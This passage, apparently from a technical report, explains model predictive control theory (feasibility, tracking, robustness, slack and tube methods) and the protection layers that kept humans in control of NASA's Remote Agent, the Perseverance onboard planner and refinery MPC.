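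Engineers can also compute such a rule in advance and store it. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with the setpoint as one of the rule's arguments. The stored rule then has the same form as a goal-conditioned policy, action = π(state, goal), although it comes from a model and a set of limits rather than from training. An operator can still enter a new setpoint, but if the model or a limit changes, someone has to recompute the rule.

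Step 1 of the cycle can be difficult when sensors cannot measure the whole state. In that case, Limon and colleagues recommend steering the plant by hand to a suitable steady condition, starting the program that estimates the state, and switching to automatic control only when the estimate's error is known to be small.

### Why the next problem has a solution

A controller that plans only a few steps ahead can reach a state from which no input keeps it within its limits. Suppose the next state is 2x + u, where x is the current state and the input u is between −1 and 1, so the state tends to move away from zero. The state must not exceed 3, the horizon is one step, and someone has entered a setpoint of 3. From x = 0.9, the controller picks u = 1 and moves to 2.8, which is close to the setpoint and within the limit. From 2.8, however, the lowest state it can reach is 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, so every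 possible input breaks the limit and the optimization problem has no solution.

The terminal set prevents this. Between −1 and 1, the controller can always choose u = −x, which leaves the state where it is. If every plan must end in that interval, the controller moves the state from 0.9 to 1 and no further. Engineers call a set *control invariant* if, from every point in it, some permitted input keeps the state inside.

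With such a terminal set, MPC has *recursive feasibility*: if the optimization has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof reuses the old plan. Suppose the controller has found the inputs

u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1)

and predicts that they lead through x(1), x(2) and so on to x(N), which is in the terminal set. It applies u(0). If the model is right, the plant is now at x(1). Consider the inputs

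u(1), …, u(N−1), v

where v is an input that keeps the state in the terminal set. All but the last of these inputs come from the old plan, so they and the states they lead to respect the limits. The last input starts from x(N), where a suitable v exists because the set is control invariant. The plan therefore ends in the terminal set, as it must. The controller may find a better plan, but it has at least this one. The same argument applies at the next step, and at every step after that.

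The shifted plan also gives a bound on the cost. Compared with the old plan, it no longer pays for the step just taken, ℓ(x(0), u(0)), but it pays for one extra step at the end. Designers choose the terminal cost so that it falls by at least the price of that extra step. If C(x) is the cost of the best plan from x, this gives

C(x(1)) ≤ C(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0))

The cost cannot go below zero, so it cannot keep falling by large amounts. The stage cost has to shrink towards zero, so the state approaches the setpoint. *Model Predictive Control* compares this to a mechanical system that loses energy to friction until it comes to rest. *Constrained model predictive control*, a survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), is the standard reference for this pair of arguments.

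They also help in practice when the solver runs out of time, because the controller can apply the next input from the shifted plan, which is still valid and still reduces the cost.

The plan has to reach the terminal set within the horizon, so a small set reduces the number of states from which the controller can start. For this reason, the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) recommends making the set as large as possible. The smallest possible set is a single point, the setpoint. A longer horizon compensates for a small set but makes every optimization problem larger. Some designs leave out the terminal set and rely on other conditions, such as a long enough horizon. Researchers are still working out when that is safe, as in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026).

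### A new setpoint can leave the controller without an answer

The proof assumed that the setpoint stays the same. In the earlier plant, the next state is x + u, with u between −1 and 1. Over a horizon of three steps, the plant can move from x = 2 to any state from −1 to 5. If the state must equal the setpoint at the end of the horizon, a setpoint of 5 has exactly one plan, which is 1, 1, 1, and a setpoint of 9 has none.

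The plant could reach the new setpoint of 9 in seven steps without breaking any limit. But changing the setpoint moves the terminal set, so the old plan, which ended in the old terminal set, is no longer a solution. The controller then has no plan and so no first input to apply. Depending on how it was programmed, it may keep the previous input, return to the previous setpoint or hand the plant over to a person.

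This complicates the use of MPC as an example of a system that readily accepts new goals. The operator can enter any number, but the basic design's guarantee applies to each fixed setpoint, not to the change from one to another. Small changes usually work and large ones may not, so an operator who urgently needs a very different setpoint is the most likely to have this problem.

Limon and colleagues give an example with momentum. The state has two parts, which behave roughly like position and speed. Position must stay between −5 and 5, and the horizon is again three steps. The plant starts at position 0.6, moving right at 2.3 per step. With the setpoint at 4.9, the controller has a plan. When the operator changes the setpoint to −4.9, the plant cannot brake, reverse and travel that far in three steps, so the controller has no solution.

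### Letting the controller choose a nearer setpoint

Limon and colleagues' remedy, *MPC for tracking*, gives the controller an *artificial setpoint* a, which it chooses afresh at each step along with the inputs. The plan has to end at a instead of s, and the stage costs measure the distance from a. A further term, the *offset cost*, charges for the distance between a and the setpoint that the operator entered:

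minimize the sum of (x(j) − a)² + (u(j) − uₐ)² over the horizon, plus offset(a, s)

subject to the model, the limits, x(N) = a, and a being a state where the plant can rest

The operator's setpoint s now appears only in the cost, not in the constraints, so changing it cannot make the problem unsolvable. The shifted-plan argument works as before, with the old artificial setpoint kept for one more step.

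In the example, let the offset cost be 20 for each unit between a and s. To keep the numbers whole, leave out the charge for inputs, although Limon and colleagues' proof requires one. With a charge, the state would slow down over the last stretch. The operator enters 9 when x = 2. The table gives the result, first with no limit on x and then with the limit "x at most 8":

| Step | State | Artificial setpoint | Cost | State, x ≤ 8 | Artificial setpoint, x ≤ 8 | Cost, x ≤ 8 |
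|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 94 | 2 | 5 | 94 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 74 | 3 | 6 | 74 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 54 | 4 | 7 | 54 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 34 | 5 | 8 | 34 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 25 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

Without the limit, the artificial setpoint stays three steps ahead of the state until it reaches 9, and the state gets there after seven steps. The state cannot get stuck at an artificial setpoint before 9. At x = a = 5, for instance, moving both up by a small distance d adds d² to the objective and subtracts 20d.

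With the limit, the state settles at 8. The remaining cost of 20 is the penalty for missing the setpoint by one unit, and no permitted plan can reduce it. Limon and colleagues prove for linear models in general that if the plant cannot rest at the requested setpoint, the controller steers it to the permitted resting point with the lowest offset cost. They keep resting points very slightly inside the limits, so with the margin in their example the state would settle at 7.9992.

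So a limit takes priority over the target here, as a dont-disturb constraint does for Weld and Etzioni's softbot. But the softbot refuses a request it cannot safely carry out, while this controller carries out as much of it as the limits allow. This helps an operator who typed 90 instead of 9. However, the plant behaves the same way for 9, 90 and 900, so the operator may not realize that the controller is steering toward an artificial setpoint unless the display also shows it.

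Even without limits, a plant with fewer inputs than controlled quantities generally can't hold all of them at arbitrary values. For example, a controller with one radiator and no other equipment can't keep both the temperature and the humidity of a room at whatever values the occupant chooses. The resulting compromise depends on how the offset cost weights the error in each.

Changing the limits is riskier than changing the setpoint. Suppose the state has settled at 8 and the operator lowers the limit to 6. The present state breaks the new limit, so the problem has no solution, and the artificial setpoint doesn't help. The operator has to lower the setpoint first, wait until the state is below 6, and then enter the new limit. MPC for tracking therefore keeps the problem solvable after one of the four kinds of correction, a change of goal, but the operator has to take care when changing limits.

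It also doesn't guarantee progress if the goal keeps changing. The cost falls from step to step while the setpoint is constant, but it can jump when someone enters a new one. An operator who switched the setpoint between 0 and 9 at every step would keep the state moving back and forth by one unit, without breaking a limit or reaching either setpoint.

A controller can easily reach some goals that it then cannot leave. Limon and colleagues use the runaway plant from earlier, whose next state is 2x + u. It can rest at x = 1 if the controller holds u at −1. But −1 is the lowest input available, so the controller cannot bring the state back down, whatever setpoint it is given later. Limon and colleagues therefore keep resting points strictly inside the limits. A margin of 0.0001 makes escape possible but slow. The distance from 1 at best doubles with each step, so getting from 0.9999 back to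 0 takes 14 steps. Under the theory, both setpoints are acceptable if the controller can eventually reach the second, but an operator might well want a wider margin.

The version described so far requires the plan to end exactly at the artificial setpoint. Limon and colleagues also describe a version in which the plan may end anywhere in a region around that setpoint, from which a simple backup rule can bring the system the rest of the way. This lets the controller start from more states and generally improves performance. *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control* (Fagiano and Teel, 2012) develops a related approach that also works when the objective is to minimize a running cost, such as energy, rather than to hold a setpoint.

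A *reference governor* achieves something similar without replacing the existing controller. It sits between the operator and the controller and adjusts the setpoint that the controller receives. At each step, it moves that setpoint as far towards the operator's request as it can while a model predicts that the plant's response will stay within the limits. If no movement is safe, it leaves the setpoint unchanged.

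Suppose an ordinary controller for the x + u plant always applies an input equal to half the distance to its setpoint. Given a setpoint of 9 at x = 2, it would compute an input of 3.5, far above the limit of 1. A governor would instead give it a setpoint of 4, which produces an input of exactly 1, then 5 when the state reaches 3, and so on up to 9. This is attractive when a plant's engineers already trust the controller, because they can add the governor without changing the controller and remove the governor if it turns out to be faulty.

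### When the plant departs from the model

Both guarantees can fail when the model is wrong. According to *Model Predictive Control*, uncertainty can push the state out of the region where the optimization has a solution and can also make the system unstable.

A small error is often harmless. In the three-step example with setpoint 5, the controller's plan at x = 2 moves the state to 3. If something pushes the state back by half a unit, it arrives at 2.5, which is still less than three steps from 5. The controller has this slack because the horizon has moved forward by one step. Only a push of more than one unit would leave it without a plan.

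At a limit, the controller has much less room for disturbances. Suppose it has settled at 8 with the limit "x at most 8", and something pushes the state up by 0.1. The planning problem now has no solution, because it requires every state in the plan, including the present one, to respect the limit. The engineers could exempt the present state, which would be enough here because the controller can step back down. But in a plant with momentum, the state may stay above the limit for several steps whatever the controller does.

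Model errors can also make the controller miss its setpoint persistently. When the state is close to the setpoint, the two-step controller covers 60% of the remaining distance at each step. If an unmodelled leak takes away 0.1 at every step, the state settles about 0.17 below the setpoint, where the controller's correction balances the leak. Engineers usually have the controller estimate the leak from its own prediction errors and add it to the model. This corrects the model quickly while the system is running, but only for the kinds of error the engineers allowed for.

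Under model-predictive control, an arbitrarily small error can destroy the stability of the controlled system. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) gives examples with nonlinear models, which arise when there are limits on the state or when a terminal constraint is combined with a short horizon. The journal version, *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004), is now the usual reference.

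A related example by Teel, which the textbook works through, is small enough to follow by hand. The state has two components, x₁ and x₂, and |x| is its distance from the origin. The input u lies between −1 and 1, and the model is

next x₁ = x₁(1 − u)

next x₂ = |x| · u

The setpoint is the origin, the horizon is two steps, and the plan must end exactly at the origin. If x₁ is not zero, the only plan that works is to apply u = 1 and then u = 0. The first step makes x₁ zero and sets x₂ to the state's previous distance from the origin, and the second makes x₂ zero. If x₁ is zero, the controller applies u = 0 immediately. From (1, 1), the state goes to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0). In the model, every starting point leads to the origin in at most two steps.

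Now suppose a disturbance adds 0.01 to both components at every step. The first move from (1, 1) ends at (0.01, 1.42) instead of (0, 1.41). Since x₁ is not zero, the controller applies u = 1 again. This moves the distance into x₂ once more, the disturbance adds another 0.01, and the cycle repeats. After a thousand steps, x₂ is above 11. A disturbance of 0.0001 would have the same effect, but more slowly.

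Recursive feasibility holds here, since the optimization has a solution at every step. Every plan reaches the origin in two steps, yet the plant moves steadily away from it. A monitor that checked only whether the solver had returned a valid plan would detect no fault. The plant moves away because the controller acts completely differently when x₁ is zero than when it is nearly zero. As Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, MPC often produces control rules with jumps of this kind.

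This behaviour cannot occur with linear models and linear limits, because the best cost then varies smoothly enough with the state to rule it out. Following the counterexamples, Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) examined nonlinear models in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*. Rawlings (2025), in a lecture on *Nonlinear model predictive control*, presents their argument that, under suitable conditions, small disturbances lead only to small deviations, even if the controller's rule has jumps. One of the conditions is a terminal region with some room in it, which Teel's example does not meet because its terminal region is a single point.

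This is reassuring, but the textbook's version of the result limits the inputs and not the states along the way, so it does not cover "x at most 8". It also shows that some size of disturbance is tolerable without giving a useful figure for a particular plant. Rawlings points out that every control system fails if the disturbance is large enough, and mentions the tsunami at Fukushima.

With nonlinear models, the solver can also cause trouble. The basic proof assumes that it finds the best plan, but it may stop at one that is only better than similar plans. Rawlings shows a simulated aircraft whose goal is to descend into a circular holding pattern, but the optimizer never finds that pattern.

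### Softened limits

Engineers don't want a controller that stops giving answers, least of all when a disturbance has just pushed the plant over a limit. The common solution is to soften the limits on the state. Instead of x ≤ 8, the problem contains

x ≤ 8 + e, with e ≥ 0

and a charge for e in the objective. The *slack variable* e is the amount by which the plan exceeds the limit. Since e can be as large as necessary, these limits can no longer leave the solver without an answer. Limits on the inputs stay hard, because a valve cannot open further than fully open.

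The penalty on e then determines whether the state settles within the limit. In the MPC for tracking example with the setpoint at 9, the penalty for missing the setpoint is 20 per unit. Suppose the controller also penalizes the largest excess over the limit among its predicted future states. If that penalty is 30 per unit, the state settles at 8 as before, and the controller brings it back if a disturbance pushes it to 8.1. If the penalty is only 10 per unit, missing the setpoint is penalized more than exceeding the limit, so the state goes to 9 and stays there. The limit is still in the program, but it doesn't affect where the plant settles.

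Many designs penalize the square of the excess, e, which makes the problem easier for some solvers but barely penalizes small violations. With a penalty of 100e², the state settles at 8.1, where the added penalty for a further small increase equals the reduction in the rest of the objective. A larger weight moves the state closer to 8 but never all the way. If the penalty is instead proportional to e and its weight is high enough, the softened controller chooses the same plan as the hard one whenever the hard one has a plan. How high the weight must be depends on the other numbers in the objective. For example, raising the offset weight from 20 to 40 to make the plant follow its setpoint more closely makes a penalty weight of 30 too low, which the designer may not notice.

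These weights are easy to get wrong. The air-conditioning researchers lost some of their test days because of their "comfort price", a weight of the same general kind. Slack variables are also used in attempts to repair Grimm and colleagues' counterexamples. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, for example, compares simulations with different slack weights and horizons.

The distinction between hard and softened limits matters for a safety argument. Under a hard constraint, the controller cannot choose a plan that its model predicts will break the limit. If the limit is softened, one can claim at most that the penalty for breaking it outweighs anything the controller could gain. To check this claim, a reviewer has to examine the whole objective, not just the list of limits.

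### Tubes: planning with room for error

*Tube MPC* keeps the limits hard and allows for model error in advance. Engineers choose a bound on how far the real next state can be from the predicted one. The controller plans with the model but keeps the planned path far enough from every limit that errors within the bound cannot take the real state across it. The "tube" is the set of states around the planned path that the plant might be in.

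For the x + u plant, suppose that the next state is really x + u + w, where w is an unknown disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2. Let z be the planned state and v the planned input. The controller applies

u = v − (x − z)

which cancels any gap between the real state and the planned one. One step later the only gap left is the new disturbance, so the real state is never more than 0.2 from the plan. To keep x at or below 8, the plan has to keep z at or below 7.8. The correction can use up to 0.2 of the input, so the planned input has to stay between −0.8 and 0.8.

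The shifted-plan argument now applies to the planned path, which the disturbance doesn't affect, and the tube bounds the difference between the real state and that path. This guarantees that if no disturbance is larger than the assumed bound, the optimization always has a solution and the real state always stays within the limits.

This safety makes the controller slower and keeps it further from the limit. The next table gives the effect for a controller that starts at 2 and has a setpoint of 9:

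| Largest disturbance | Highest planned state | Largest planned step | Steps until the plan settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 26 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | never |

In the last row, the controller needs its entire input range for corrections and has none left for moving. It reserves this range even when there is no disturbance, because it has to plan for the largest one.

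The width of the tube depends on both the disturbance and how well the correction works. If each step shrinks the gap to a fraction c of its size and adds an error of at most w, a gap that starts below w/(1 − c) never exceeds it. With w = 0.2, a correction that removes only half the gap at each step gives a width of 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, twice the width for a correction that removes all of it. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses a formula of this form with a model learned from data, and tightens each limit in proportion to the width of the tube.

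For linear models, simple tubes need little more computation during operation than ordinary MPC, according to *Model Predictive Control*. Mayne, Seron and Raković published a method for linear systems with bounded disturbances in 2005. Nonlinear models are more difficult because the same error can grow in one part of the plant's range and die out in another. In *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022), the controller also predicts the width of the tube, and the terminal set bounds both the width and the state. *Stochastic MPC* is less cautious because it requires the state to respect the limits only with a given probability, say 99%, so it doesn't have to plan for the rarest disturbances.

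Someone still has to supply the bound, and the guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within it. For the heating controller whose model ignored the open window, the bound would have to be 1.5 degrees an hour. The controller would then keep the room well above its lower limit all winter in case someone opened a window, and few occupants would pay for the extra heating. It is usually more sensible to choose a bound that covers ordinary disturbances and to handle the others with separate protection layers.

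## What protected the spacecraft and plants that used these methods

A *protection layer* is a separate device or procedure that keeps a system safe even if its main controller fails. A household fuse, for example, cuts the current if a washing machine short-circuits, whatever the machine's own program is doing. NASA put several such layers around the planner it flew on a spacecraft in 1999, and engineers put them around MPC in refineries and chemical plants. Anyone citing these systems as precedents needs to know how much of their safety came from the layers.

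### A planner in control of Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, in October 1998. Ground teams normally controlled a probe by writing a detailed, timed list of commands for each activity. For parts of one week in May 1999, an AI program called Remote Agent took over that work, and the ground team gave it goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the two goals in the program's long-term file: spend an hour a day working out the probe's position, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

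Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe four components:

- The *mission manager* picked the goals for the next planning period and combined them with a forecast of the probe's state.
- The *planner* turned the goals and the forecast into a schedule of tasks.
- The *executive* broke each task into commands, sent them and monitored the results. If it could neither carry out nor repair a plan, it dropped the plan, tried to put the probe in a safe state and asked for a new one.
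- The *diagnosis module*, called Livingstone, compared the commands with the sensor readings, worked out which part had failed and recommended a repair.

To work out the probe's position, for example, the planner's model required pictures of certain asteroids. The planner got the list of asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled a camera session for each, and added turns where needed to point the camera. The executive then commanded the individual snapshots and checked that the camera stayed on. This planner handled durations and simultaneous tasks, which the disk example lacked, but its goals, starting state and model were still separate inputs.

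### What the tests covered

The developers tested mostly on cheap computers with simulated spacecraft, because the most realistic test equipment ran in real time and other teams needed it too. On one of the realistic systems, they ran only ten tests in four weeks. Nayak and colleagues report that tests on the cheaper machines exposed more than 800 bugs in six months, all of which the team fixed.

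Other counts are lower. Bernard and colleagues list 580 problem reports over two years, some of which were requests or reminders. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, put the number of bugs at 100 to 200 in 18 months. Developers fixed many bugs without filing a report, which may account for part of the difference.

The planner had more problem reports than any other component, 233 of the 580. The team filed 211 of them by the end of 1998 and 22 in the last months before the flight. In most of the late reports, the planner worked correctly but ran out of time. The testers had assumed that the probe would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The mission had also asked for a shorter experiment. When the team compressed a six-day scenario into two days, the spare time between tasks disappeared, and the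 planner had to undo and redo many more of its choices.

An independent program checked the Remote Agent planner's plans. Unlike VAL, which relies on the planner's domain alone, it also used a second set of requirements written in formal logic, and spacecraft engineers had reviewed the English versions (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000, *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*). A plan could therefore satisfy the planner's model and still fail the check. The checker could miss a bad plan if a requirement was mistranslated from English or if nobody had thought of it.

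Even with this automation, running and analysing 289 test cases took six weeks of work. The testers concentrated on goals close to those they expected to use in flight. Smith and colleagues say this gave high confidence near those goals and very low confidence for other sets of goals. This is an important limitation for any goal-parameterized system, because an operator can enter a new goal in minutes and the test results may not apply to it.

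The team gave special attention to replanning after a fault, because a fault could happen at any moment. The two-day scenario had 172,800 possible start times for a new plan, one for each second. Engineers who knew the model identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, ran 88 tests at, near or between them, and found two more bugs. Their analysis also showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of the start times, so they prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened. The executive requested plans while the probe was in an idle state, and according to Smith and colleagues, the probe could remain in that state indefinitely without harm.

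### Thirty-five hours in flight

The experiment began on 17 May 1999. An unrelated fault had put the probe into safe mode eleven days earlier, and the recovery took so long that the team skipped a 12-hour trial run and went straight to the two-day scenario.

The planner was soon backtracking more than it had in rehearsal, which worried the team, but it still produced a correct plan. The team later discovered that the file of asteroid goals on the probe differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one they had tested. Nayak and colleagues rightly count this as evidence that the planner could cope with last-minute changes of goal. But the operators had also given the spacecraft different goals from the ones they thought they had, and they learned of the mistake only because someone was watching a graph of the search.

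The agent handled its first simulated fault, a camera that would not switch off, by making a new plan. At about 7:00 on the second morning, the team noticed that the agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The probe and the rest of the agent seemed healthy. Controllers sent low-level commands to the agent's executive to find out more, then stopped the experiment, which had met about 70% of its objectives.

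The cause was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when two parts of a program happen to act in a particular order. Two threads of the executive, which ran side by side, each signalled the other when it had finished something. They could lock up as follows:

1. The first thread checks whether a signal has arrived. None has, so it decides to wait for one.
2. Before it starts waiting, the second thread sends its signal. The first thread misses it.
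3. The first thread goes to sleep until the next signal.
4. The second thread waits for a reply, which only the first thread can send.

Neither thread could wake the other. In the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the developer Nicola Muscettola said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug.

The team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight, in about ten hours, to cover the remaining objectives. They also wrote a fix for the bug, but the mission managers refused to send it to the probe because it had not been tested enough. They thought the deadlock was unlikely to recur in six hours and flew with the bug. The second run, on 21 May, completed the objectives despite another fault. A message about the state of the engine was lost before it reached the agent, which left the agent with incorrect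 information about the engine. The agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence, and the error did no harm.

Smith and colleagues found no fault in the planner during 35 hours of flight. Of the two problems that occurred, one was in the code that carried out plans and the other was in the link that delivered measurements. A proof that every plan reaches its goal in the model would not have prevented either.

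### The controls around the agent

Four arrangements limited what the agent could do to the probe.

The first protection was the RAX manager (RAX stood for Remote Agent Experiment), a program in the ordinary flight software that handled all communication between that software and the agent. To shut the agent down, the manager cut off communication before stopping the agent, so a hung or misbehaving agent could send nothing more to the spacecraft while it was closing. Nayak and colleagues say this mechanism was an important factor in convincing the mission team that controllers could easily regain control of the spacecraft.

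The second safeguard was a single command that disabled the agent completely. Ground controllers or the probe's automatic fault protection could send it. The developers set the agent to react to faults slightly earlier than the fault protection did, which gave the agent a chance to fix them. If the agent took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault. The planner had no reason to prevent its own shutdown, but the disabling command did not depend on that.

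The mission also let the agent control only some of the probe's systems, and limited its engine time to about 12 hours to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. In March 1999, because of concerns about temperature, the mission added a requirement that the agent not switch the camera off. The team met this requirement by leaving the simulated "stuck on" fault active for the whole two-day scenario. The agent received false readings indicating that the camera would not switch off, and planned around them.

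Finally, the team looked for improper commands before the flight. Spacecraft engineers reviewed records of the agent's actions in normal test runs, and software checked those records against the *flight rules*, the mission's list of things the spacecraft must not do. These ground checks were not a *safety filter*, which would have examined each command in flight and replaced the dangerous ones.

With these controls in place, the team reasoned that the agent could endanger the probe in only two ways: by using too much memory, computing time or transmission capacity, or by sending improper commands. They tested the first by having the agent run a script designed to use up those resources. The second was harder to rule out because the reviewers had seen the agent's commands only in the scenarios the team had thought to run.

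The four kinds of correction had mixed results. Stopping the agent worked when it was needed, although the engine had already run past its planned stopping time. Preparing new goals took about ten hours, including testing, but Bernard and colleagues describe writing the goal file as a "black art" that only one or two people on the team had mastered. The limit on the camera took effect through a false sensor reading. Corrections to the software were the slowest. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every change, and it rejected 18 of 66 proposals, including six of the last ten. Each fix required new tests, and it was often safer to leave a known bug in place and avoid the situations that triggered it. Bernard and colleagues say the same problem kept them from making late changes to the agent's models.

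### A bug that a model checker had seen before

The deadlock had a precedent in the same program. A *model checker* takes a simplified version of a program and explores every order in which its parts could act, whereas ordinary tests try only the orders that happen to occur. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and stated two properties it should have. Each task should release everything it has reserved before it ends, and if a condition on the spacecraft fails, every task that relies on that condition should be stopped.

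SPIN found five errors, four of which broke one of these properties. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. One had the same form as the later deadlock. A program checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, but an event could arrive between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues suggested joining the two steps so that nothing could happen between them.

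The 1999 deadlock occurred in a part of the executive that programmers wrote after the 1997 study. The study's purpose was to evaluate model checking, and nobody had the task or the staff to extend it to the rest of the program.

After the failure, the same research group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried to find the bug without being told where it was. They received the code on a Friday. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and a second team built a model of them without knowing what the first suspected. On Sunday morning, their tool reported a deadlock, the same one that had occurred in flight.

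This is good evidence for model checking, but people did much of the work. Members of both teams recognized the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. Building the 1997 model had taken 12 person-weeks, whereas each run of the checker took at most 20 seconds. The researchers also simplified the code without proving that the model preserved every error. They gained certainty about the order of events in a small, well-chosen piece of code, which 300 hours of testing on the mission's flight testbed had not provided.

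### The planner on Perseverance

Onboard planners have since flown for much longer. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists one that operated on the satellite Earth Observing One for over 12 years, until 2017. The most ambitious is on NASA's Perseverance rover, where it has been part of regular operations since 5 October 2023, according to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024).

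The rover's planner has a narrower job than Remote Agent in one respect, because people on Earth still choose the rover's activities. The planner mainly decides when to do them, when to heat the equipment and when the rover should sleep. Operators used to fix these times in advance, with generous allowances for cold weather and slow progress, much of which went unused. The planner uses the actual temperature and battery charge, and reschedules when an activity ends early, runs late or fails.

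The Mars 2020 onboard planner also uses a simpler search. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes a method that schedules one activity at a time and never backtracks. It can therefore miss a schedule that a complete planner would find, but it doesn't get stuck in the kind of search that caused problems for Remote Agent. Reich and Chien report a proof that it always finishes. In the first year, the planner took an average of six seconds per scheduling cycle on a 133 MHz processor that it shared with about 90 other tasks.

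Gaines says that the planner operates under the same protections that guard the rover against human command errors. Other software checks the constraints on each activity, settles conflicts over equipment, and monitors power, battery charge and temperature. The planner cannot drive the rover or take a picture directly. It starts command sequences of the kind that operators used before. To put the rover to sleep, it sends a request to the same program that handles such requests from Earth, which checks that the rover will be awake for its next scheduled communication. The planner has no control over when those communications happen. This last restriction is very important for correctability, because operators need the radio link to change anything else.

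In the first year, five incident reports involved flaws in the planner's software, and two of those incidents made the rover miss an activity. In one of the two, a flaw made the rover reject a whole plan file that it had received in an unusual way. Operators kept using the planner in later planning cycles. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that it had executed 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. Operators had never returned to the old method because of an anomaly, though they did so when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. A conference abstract with the same main title (Chien, 2026) extends the count to over 400 plans and 700 days as of December 2025.

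These figures come from the laboratory that built the planner, but they cover two years of daily use on a very expensive machine, which is much stronger evidence than 35 hours on a technology probe. They don't show how the planner would have fared without the layers beneath it. Its developers also had an unusual advantage because testing began after the rover had spent some 500 days on Mars under the old method, so they could convert real plans into test cases and use measured durations and temperatures. They then ran three trials on the rover, covering only basic functions, before the planner entered regular use.

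According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover's team also used a vision-capable AI instead of human route planners to create the route for a drive in December 2025. The onboard planner's safety record provides little evidence about the safety of this system, which interprets images instead of scheduling activities under hand-written rules.

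### MPC in the middle of a plant

Engineers in France and at Shell Oil in the United States developed industrial MPC in the 1970s. In a 2003 survey, Qin and Badgwell used vendors' figures through the end of 1999 to count more than 4,500 applications. Refineries were the largest group. The survey established that MPC was a mature industrial technology, but a count of installations doesn't show how many of the controllers were still switched on or what kept the plants safe.

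In a refinery, MPC usually occupies the middle of a hierarchy:

| Layer | How often it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Economic optimizer | Every few hours | Calculates the most profitable operating conditions from prices and a model of the plant |
| MPC | Every minute or so | Moves the plant towards those conditions within its limits, by changing the setpoints of the basic loops |
| Basic control loops | Every second or faster | Each holds one flow, pressure, temperature or level at its setpoint, usually by moving a valve |
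| Safety instrumented system | Continuously | Shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold |

Operators supervise the first three layers and can take over from any of them. The controller often gets its goal from another program, and its actions set the goals for the simpler controllers below it.

This arrangement makes MPC easy to switch off. If MPC has set the flow into a vessel to 50 tonnes an hour when the operator turns it off, the flow loop continues to hold 50, and the operator can type in another value. Nothing has to be rebuilt or restarted. Engineers usually add a timer that switches MPC off automatically if its program stops responding.

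Holding the last setpoint is not always safe, though. If only 45 tonnes an hour are leaving the vessel, its contents grow by five tonnes an hour after MPC stops, so a vessel with room for another ten tonnes will overflow in two hours unless somebody acts. The basic loops provide time to respond, and the safety instrumented system is the backup if nobody does.

### What ordinary control may claim

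A *safety instrumented system* has its own sensors, its own logic and its own valves or switches. In the vessel, a second level sensor might trigger a valve that closes the inlet when the level reaches 90%, regardless of the controller's goal. IEC 61511, the process industry's international standard for such systems, requires them to be separate enough from ordinary control that a failure of the controller does not compromise them.

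The standard also limits how much protection safety engineers may credit to ordinary control, which includes MPC. It measures protection by a *risk reduction factor*, where a factor of 10 means that a protective function fails one time in ten when the plant needs it. A company may claim a factor of at most 10 for a protective function in its ordinary control system, unless it builds that system to the standard's requirements for safety systems. Safety instrumented functions start above 10, and the more demanding grades reach factors in the thousands.

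A related rule covers the harm that the controller itself might cause. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years. Suppose that such a failure would overfill the vessel, and that the plant has two independent safeguards:

| Safeguards working independently | Risk reduction factor | Expected time between overflows |
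|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11.4 years |
| A separate alarm, with an operator who responds | 10 | 114 years |
| The alarm and an automatic shut-off | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 11,400 years |

This calculation doesn't depend on the controller's mathematics. An engineer who replaces a simple controller with MPC, including a hard constraint on the level and a proof of recursive feasibility, still has to start from 11.4 years. This is reasonable because the proof doesn't cover a stuck sensor, a crashed computer or a wrong number in the model, which are typical causes of these failures.

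The result depends on the safeguards being independent. If the controller, the alarm and the shut-off all read the same level sensor, and it sticks at 50%, the controller keeps filling the vessel and neither the alarm nor the shut-off activates. For that kind of failure, the factor of 1,000 falls to 1. Two programs running on different computers can also fail together if they rely on the same faulty model.

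### Models that go out of date

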